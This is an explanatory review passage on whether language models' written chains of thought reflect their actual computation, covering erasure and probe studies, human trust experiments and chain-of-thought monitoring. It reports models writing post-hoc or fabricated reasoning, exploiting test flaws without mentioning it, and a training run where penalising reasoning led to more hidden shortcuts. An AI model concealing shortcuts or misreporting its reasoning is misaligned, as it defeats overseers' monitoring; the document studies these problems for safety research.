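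They tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on questions about science, sports and general knowledge. The erasure was fairly precise, since at least 94% of answers to other questions from the same set stayed the same and MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.3 points. Erasing at least one sentence changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the questions, while inserting a mistake into the written chain changed it in 16% to 65%. Erasure had the larger effect in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

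Tutek and colleagues counted only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without steps. The simpler measure from 2023 would treat all of these as cases where the model didn't rely on its steps. But some of those chains were like the pupil's mental long multiplication: the model didn't need to write the steps down, but it did use the knowledge in them. The percentages are probably underestimates, because the erasure may have failed or the model may have had another way to reach the same answer.

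Stronger erasure changed the answer more often, with a correlation of 0.935. The researchers took this to mean that the chains are generally faithful, but stronger erasure may also damage neighbouring knowledge. When they asked people how well each sentence supported the model's answer, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of erasing the sentence, so the sentences people found most convincing were mostly not the ones that most affected the answer.

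### Steps with little effect

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences, and some of those sentences may matter while others don't. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each step by slightly changing the numbers in it and measuring how the probability of the model's final answer changes. They do this twice, because a chain often contains the same result more than once. If a model calculates something and then checks it, spoiling the check alone may do nothing, since the original calculation is still there. So they also spoil all the earlier steps and see whether an intact check can rescue the answer. The score is the average of the two effects:

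$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p(y \mid C, s) - p(y \mid C, s')\big| + \big|p(y \mid C', s) - p(y \mid C', s')\big|\Big).$$

Here $y$ is the model's final answer, $s$ is the step, $C$ is everything before it, and a prime marks the spoiled version. Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, which means changing it moves the probability by at most half a percentage point on average.

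On competition problems from MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this standard, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The decorative steps were scattered among steps that did matter. Most were intermediate calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its work.

The scores have practical value. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains. Its average length on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but 66% is roughly what remained.)

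A low score doesn't prove that the model ignored a step, though. If a model corrected 7 + 8 = 16 to 15 and carried on, it would get a low score for that step even though it had taken the step into account. Zhao and colleagues also make the model answer immediately after each step, so a plan that only helps twenty lines later may look useless. They acknowledge that their method can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer.

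Du and colleagues avoid the problem with plans by having the model finish its reply many times from each point. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem incorrectly, which did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, because the coordinates did contain a wrong sign. The two remarks look equally important on the page. Models asked to judge such chains were better than a simple baseline at finding the steps that mattered, but fell well short of the best possible score. Even after special training, they did poorly on chains that ended in right answers.

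Nearly every reply to the AIME problems had at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer, while such steps were less common on easier school problems. However, this method only finds steps that change the likely answer, so it can miss others the model needs. If a model always gets a long sum right, rerunning it from any line gives the same answer, so no line counts as important, even though the model may need them all.

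### Two calculations traced inside a model

All these tests probe the network from outside. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for the network from parts that respond to recognisable things, such as numbers ending in 9, and mapped how those parts influenced one another on a given prompt. They then checked the map by changing the corresponding activity in the real network.

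To add 36 and 59, the model used parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the total, and another computed the last digit, which is 5 when numbers ending in 6 and 9 are added. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach that method, but the researchers found a different one in the network. The model's explanation came after the answer, so it isn't a chain of thought. It resembles the reasons given by Nisbett and Wilson's volunteers, which an outsider could have guessed.

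The other case does involve a chain of thought. A user asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4. The model couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 0.8 × 5 is 4. Inside the network, it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8. On an easier problem involving the square root of 0.64, it did calculate the 0.8 that it wrote down.

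Each case is a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other work on model internals also finds that the same text can accompany different computations. Pan and colleagues describe studies of questions that require linking two facts, in which the linking fact sometimes appears in the network's activations and the model sometimes goes straight from the question to a familiar answer. A chain of thought that names the linking fact would read the same in both cases.

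### When the answer is settled before the text shows it

Siddharth Boppana and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, examined thousands of ordinary chains of thought for *Reasoning Theater* (2026). They used two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters. The four-option questions came from a corrected version of MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

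At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe read the network's activations up to that point. The researchers had trained it on other chains to predict which option the model would eventually choose.
- They interrupted the model and forced it to answer, as in the 2023 test that cuts the chain short.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and reported which answer it pointed to, if any. It could reply "N/A", so that it wouldn't solve the question itself.

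On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning of the chain, while the text reader matched them only later. One question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe was more than 90% confident of the final answer from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

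The researchers measured the difference by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the length of the chain and comparing the slopes at every 5% of that length. A gap between the slopes near zero means that each new stretch of text improved the probe's predictions about as much as the reader's. A large gap means that the text gave the reader information that the probe could already find in the network.

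| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is striking for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, since 0.227 is more than half of 0.435. The measure also can't detect a constant lag. If the reader were behind the probe by the same amount throughout, the slopes would match and the gap would be zero. The probe and the forced answers were in fact somewhat ahead of the reader on GPQA-Diamond too.

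The researchers also stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident. On MMLU, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, with a threshold of 80%, it also kept 97% of its accuracy and used 50% fewer tokens. So even on hard questions, R1 wrote much of its text after its answer was fairly predictable.

Model size also mattered. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one of the smaller models trained to imitate R1, the probe began near chance on MMLU and improved mostly in the second half of the chain. For the full R1, the probe was accurate almost immediately, so the full model can need almost no reasoning on a question that the smaller one has to work through.

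In the chains that settle early, the model's activations predict the answer before the text reveals it. The researchers call these chains "performative", which implies more pretence than their evidence shows. A person who is fairly sure of an answer but checks the other options anyway might show the same pattern.

### "Aha" and "wait"

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's "aha moment" as a sign of emerging insight. If such passages were only a habit of style, they should be equally common whether or not the probe is confident throughout. Goodfire's researchers used Gemini to label every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation in its answers to MMLU questions. In 215 of 522 replies, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. The labelled steps made up 2.0% of all steps in these replies and 4.5% in the others.

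This is good evidence that the passages are related to uncertainty inside the network. But it doesn't justify the paper's statement that they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief. If the two groups of replies were equally long, about a quarter of the passages would come from replies in which the probe's reading stayed steady.

Sometimes the text and the probe change together. On a question about Python 3, R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 its text mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another option. But the researchers found no consistent timing. On MMLU, R1's reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift in the probe as at other times, but this wasn't true on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed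 with the number of steps the researchers allowed between a reconsideration and a shift. An "aha" therefore suggests that the model was uncertain about the question, but not that it discovered something at that moment.

### What a probe can't show

A probe finds information that predicts the answer, but the model might not be using that information or might not yet have settled on that answer. A probe trained on thousands of questions could also learn which kinds of question tend to have which kinds of answer. The forced answers are a useful check because they come from the model itself, and on MMLU they agreed with the probe. But being interrupted is unusual for the model, and it may give a guess that it would later have revised.

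In the *Reasoning Theater* experiments, a simple probe applied to one token at a time did little better than chance, while the successful probe combined activations from the whole chain so far. Both require access to the network's activations, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. Choosing among four options is also much easier than reading out an open-ended answer.

Probes are even less reliable at recognising unfaithful chains. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on five sets of chains already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. With the model Qwen3, ordinary probes scored between 0.46 and 0.82, where guessing gets 0.5. The paper's own method tracks how activations change across layers and over the course of the chain, and translates those changes into words. It did better, averaging about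 0.75, but would still misjudge many chains.

### Whether information passes through the steps

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to define what all these tests measure. Let $P$ be the prompt, $C$ the chain of thought and $A$ the answer. They require three things of a faithful chain. First, the chain alone should be enough to predict the answer, so the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ should be low. Second, the prompt should add nothing about the answer that isn't in the chain, so $I(P; A \mid C)$ should be close to zero. Third, changing the chain should change the answer. An unmentioned cue that affects the answer violates the second requirement, and steps that the model ignores violate the third.

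Jia and colleagues tested ways of measuring these properties on two models that mention planted hints at different rates, 89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. One measure, which hides the chain from the model and records how much its answer changes, ranked the two models in the wrong order. This supports the objection from 2024, because the effect of removing the steps doesn't reliably show what they disclose. Gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token, ranked the models correctly.

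Jia and colleagues then studied how training affects the flow of information. They gave a small model arithmetic problems along with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and rewarded only right answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the guess, mostly without mentioning it. In another experiment, a model had to repair faulty programs but could also pass the visible tests by listing the expected outputs. With ordinary training, it often listed the outputs and almost never mentioned this in its chain of thought.

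The researchers changed the training so that only the tokens in the chain of thought directly affected the weight updates. The models still took shortcuts, but their chains showed it much more often. The effect also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without hints. When this model later followed a wrong hint, its steps usually showed the hint, whereas an ordinarily trained model's steps showed hints less often as training went on. Both models followed wrong hints about equally often.

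### How a model learns to skip its steps

Rewards aren't the only possible cause of steps that the model ignores. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, produced such steps in tiny transformers that learned only to predict the next token. Each training example was a short calculation with one intermediate step, such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96.$$

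The arithmetic wraps around at 97, like hours on a clock, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers put random errors into some problems and some intermediate steps. After training, they replaced the 18 with another number and checked whether the answer matched the altered step or the original problem.

When errors in the steps were rare, the models followed the altered step. Above a certain error rate, they calculated the answer directly from the problem and ignored the step, although they still wrote one. With errors in 1% of problems and 10% of steps, a single model learned both methods in turn. Early in training it learned to use the step, since subtracting is easier than multiplying and then subtracting. Later it learned to do the whole calculation at once, which was more accurate because the problems contained fewer errors than the steps. In between, it became very uncertain whenever the problem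 and the step conflicted.

When the problem was harder to solve in one go, it took more errors in the steps before the models began to skip them. The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning, and three-layer networks may learn differently from large ones. But it offers a simple reason why dependence on the steps should vary with difficulty, because a written result is of little use to a model that can work it out as reliably on its own.

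The other methods mostly gave similar results. Steps changed answers more often on long sums than on short ones, turning points were more common in AIME problems than in school problems, and R1's text kept up with its internal computation on GPQA-Diamond but lagged behind it on MMLU. How much a model relies on its steps depends on how hard the problem is for that model, so a small model may need steps that a large one writes but does not need.

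There are exceptions among both easy and hard problems. In the study of decorative steps, larger models generally had fewer such steps, even though the problems should have been easier for them. The share of decorative steps may depend as much on how repetitively a model has learned to write as on which steps it needs. A problem can also be too hard for the steps to help. The smallest models of 2023 gained little or nothing from writing them, and when Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't calculate a cosine, it made up a number that fitted the user's answer.

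## What readers can rely on in the written steps, 2025 to 2026

Most people who read a chain of thought want to know whether to believe the answer. They can't train a probe or look inside the network, so they have to judge from the question, the written steps and the answer itself.

### Judging an answer by its reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether a model's explanation helps readers judge if its answer is right. They recruited high school graduates because they wanted people who could follow a solution but not find one. Each participant got eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

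There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
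| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw the chain of thought accepted more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, but they accepted wrong answers about as often. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that chains of thought make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. Acceptance of wrong answers rose only with the one-sided argument, by about four points, and fell by seven points with arguments on both sides, the format that the researchers favour. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so either difference could easily be chance.

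Their better evidence comes from participants' ratings of whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When participants found R1's chain helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be right. The published figures imply that they accepted about 84% of the wrong answers in these cases, compared with 22% when they found the chain unhelpful. But they rated the chain after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that when people saw flawed reasoning, their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer.

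People found R1's own chain helpful in 57% of cases and the one-sided argument helpful in 83%. Another model wrote that argument after R1 had answered. Like the outsiders' guesses in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, the argument could be convincing even though that model had no special access to what R1 had done.

The chain seemed to help only when people didn't already know the answer. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, they judged 62% of answers correctly with the chain and 47% without it. On problems they said they couldn't solve, the figures were 59% and 47%. On problems they said they knew, they did better without the chain, though these subgroups were small.

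### Text that helps models and text that helps people

R1's chains had also received poor ratings in an earlier study from the same group. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked whether the steps that people find clearest are also the best for training a model. They used questions about events that overlap in time, such as which job someone held while living in a certain city. Each question came with a passage containing the relevant facts.

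Researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of steps: R1's chains of thought, summaries of those chains, explanations written afterwards, and correct steps that a program extracted from the passage. For three of the four models, R1's chains produced the highest accuracy. The program's steps were less useful than the summaries or the explanations.

The researchers then had 100 people rate the steps, with 25 people for each kind. People gave R1's chains 3.46 out of 5 for whether they could follow each step without confusion, and gave the program's steps 4.84. They found R1's chains much more frustrating, at 4.58 compared with 2.42. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought only to improve performance and should produce explanations for users separately.

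However, the kinds of steps differed in length as well as clarity. R1's chains were often long, while the summaries had to be under 100 words. The longer text may have given the small models more to learn from or more passes in which to compute, so the experiment doesn't show that confusing text is better for them.

A chain of thought can be useful even to people who give it a low rating. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rated the full chain the least helpful format, but it led to as many correct judgments as any other. *ReTrace* (2025) turned chains of thought into interactive diagrams, which gave people a better overview of how the reasoning was organised. But the questions were easy, and people judged 17 of 18 answers correctly from the raw text, compared with 16 and 17 from the two kinds of diagram.

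### Predicting what a model will do

An explanation might also help a reader predict how the model would respond if the question changed. Suppose a model advises against a loan and gives the applicant's low income as the reason. A reader would expect different advice if the income doubled, but not if the applicant moved to another street.

Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a measurement. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the first model's answer and a changed version of the question. It then predicts the first model's new answer, once with the explanation and once without. The score is

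$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}.$$

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 10 points. The subtraction matters because a predictor can often guess from the question alone. Nisbett and Wilson set much the same standard for people's reports about themselves.

Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations help predict how the models will answer changed versions of a question. But the models gave these explanations after answering, so the result is only indirect evidence about chains of thought. An explanation can also improve predictions while leaving out something that influenced the answer, such as a planted cue that stays the same in all the changed questions.

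*Would this change your answer?* used ordinary prompts and, unlike Mayne and colleagues, found no gain from explanations by either of two Qwen models of very different sizes. It used five predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The paper suggests that the results may differ because of the tasks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which applies the test to human readers as well as models, points out that the gain may also be near zero because predictions were already accurate without an explanation.

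### A warning or an explanation

Developers can also use chains of thought to catch a model doing something it shouldn't. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is a rare opportunity for AI safety. The paper has about 40 authors, many from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They want automated monitors to read the steps and flag anything suspicious, so developers can block the reply or examine it more closely. When models have exploited a flaw in a test, their steps have often made this explicit, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

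Korbak and colleagues think monitoring the written steps works partly because models have to write down some of their reasoning. The theorems on serial computation suggest that at least part of a sufficiently elaborate plan should appear in those steps. Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to, but this habit is a weaker basis for monitoring because training might remove it.

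Korbak and colleagues expect pretraining to keep the text readable, since a model that has learned from human text tends to use words as people do. They also concede that the model may not write down the incriminating part of its reasoning, and that some harmful actions take little reasoning. A harmless-looking chain is therefore not strong evidence that the model is safe, though a suspicious one is still a good reason to investigate.

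*CoT Is Not Explainability*, by Barez and colleagues (2025), argues that a model's written steps do not amount to an explanation of its answer. This is compatible with most of what Korbak and colleagues say, because explaining an answer is harder than giving a warning. If a model writes that it chose a drug because of a patient's kidney results, a doctor needs to know that this was the actual reason, whereas a monitor needs only enough evidence to become suspicious. METR's experiments with difficult cues showed that steps can provide that evidence even when they give a false account of how the model reached its answer.

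Kambhampati's group disagrees with Korbak and colleagues more directly, saying that trust should come from having the user, or software built for that kind of problem, check the answer itself. This is good advice for a route through a maze or a program that comes with tests. It helps less with medical advice that nobody can check in time, or when a developer wants to know why a model deleted a file.

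They cite the experiment by Palod and colleagues as showing that people accept more wrong answers when they see the steps, but the experiment's figures don't show this. More plausibly, they predict that any readable meaning in the steps may fade as developers do more reinforcement learning that rewards only answers. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because they have the same worry.

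The two groups draw opposite conclusions from this. Kambhampati and colleagues would give up readability because it can reduce accuracy and encourage misplaced trust. Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well monitors can read the steps, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if readability declines during training. Misplaced trust is mainly a danger for users, whereas developers, who can combine the warnings with other checks, are the main people who can use them.

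Measuring readability is easier than measuring faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to score whether a reader can follow the steps and how much of the reasoning the steps cover. This takes little enough compute to repeat throughout training. But the scoring model receives only the text, so a plausible account of reasoning that never took place could also score well.

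### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding or penalising a model's written steps could make them less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task, for instance by getting a faulty program to pass its tests without fixing it.

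Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the text became. Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 mentioned and 11 unmentioned. If the total rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end, 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have thought shortcuts were becoming much rarer.

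Reinforcement learning can produce this result without any intention to conceal. A reply that takes a shortcut without discussing it may earn the reward and avoid the penalty that discussing it would bring, so training makes such replies more probable. The penalty works as intended only if it also applies to shortcuts detected in the solution, or if solving the problem properly is just as easy.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although the accident affected only one small run, which was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

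*CoT Monitoring* reports that OpenAI's models found more complex shortcuts, which were harder to detect, as the company scaled up reinforcement learning. Developers who look for these shortcuts by hand are unlikely to keep up.

Training can also affect the written steps indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final reply, so training a model to make its replies more agreeable may change its reasoning too. If raters can see the steps, they may favour answers that come with attractive reasoning.

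A change of architecture could weaken the link without any such pressure. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a press report that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique for reasoning outside the usual written sequence. If a model can take more steps that depend on one another before it writes a word, it has to write fewer of them down. This weakens the argument that elaborate plans must appear in the written steps.

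### Training for faithful steps

Some researchers are trying to train models to write more informative steps rather than less incriminating ones. Hase and Potts (2026) use a method that Jia and colleagues call counterfactual simulation training. They reward a model's chain of thought when it helps a second model predict how the first would answer changed versions of the question. The reward is based on the kind of test that Mayne and colleagues used.

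Whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour may depend on how strong the predictor is. In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from trained models helped weaker predictors but made stronger ones less accurate. The models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their behaviour, and these were often wrong, though even unreliable information may help a weak predictor.

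Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose a more general approach. (They don't mean voting over many chains, which has the same name.) Usual training scores each reply separately, but they want to score groups of related replies. For two related questions $x_1$ and $x_2$ with replies $y_1$ and $y_2$, training would raise the average value of

$$\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2),$$

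which might be 0 when the replies are consistent and −1 when they are not. If two questions differ only in what the user hopes to hear, for example, the replies should agree.

The same idea can apply to a model's account of itself. If a model writes that a user's opinion didn't affect its answer, but the answer changes when the opinion does, its account is inconsistent with its behaviour. Developers could remove the inconsistency by training the model either to report the influence or to keep the opinion from affecting its answer, though only reporting the influence would make the account more informative.

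A model can be consistent by giving everyone the same wrong answer, so Pres and colleagues combine their consistency objective with ordinary training on correct answers. Other researchers have used consistency objectives to make models less sensitive to misleading cues, but Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users.

Jia and colleagues keep the reward unchanged but change how the model learns from it. One of their methods lets only the tokens in the chain of thought directly affect the weight updates. Another blocks part of the learning signal, so the model still reads the question when it answers, but training can't directly strengthen the connections from the question to the answer. Neither method needs a simulator or a judge, so the model can't learn to satisfy one. In some settings, their methods made shortcuts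 more visible in the steps and also made models less likely to follow wrong hints. The largest model they trained had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the most widely used models have.

### Summaries in place of the raw text

Users of the leading models usually see a summary instead of the chain of thought. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* still described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model that shows its working. Kambhampati and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now hide the raw text, citing proprietary concerns, but still charge for the hidden tokens, which makes the bills hard to audit.

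Korbak and colleagues give arguments for and against publishing the raw steps and make no recommendation. If users could read the steps, they could notice problems and report them. But publishing them would also give companies a legal and commercial reason to train models to write steps that look respectable, which could make monitoring less reliable.

A company's own monitors can still read the raw text when it is hidden from users, so the kind of oversight that Korbak and colleagues want remains possible, but outsiders can't check how well it works. Users get a text that may omit a warning sign or tidy up a confused argument. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read a summary of R1's reasoning judged 56% of its answers correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw only the answers.
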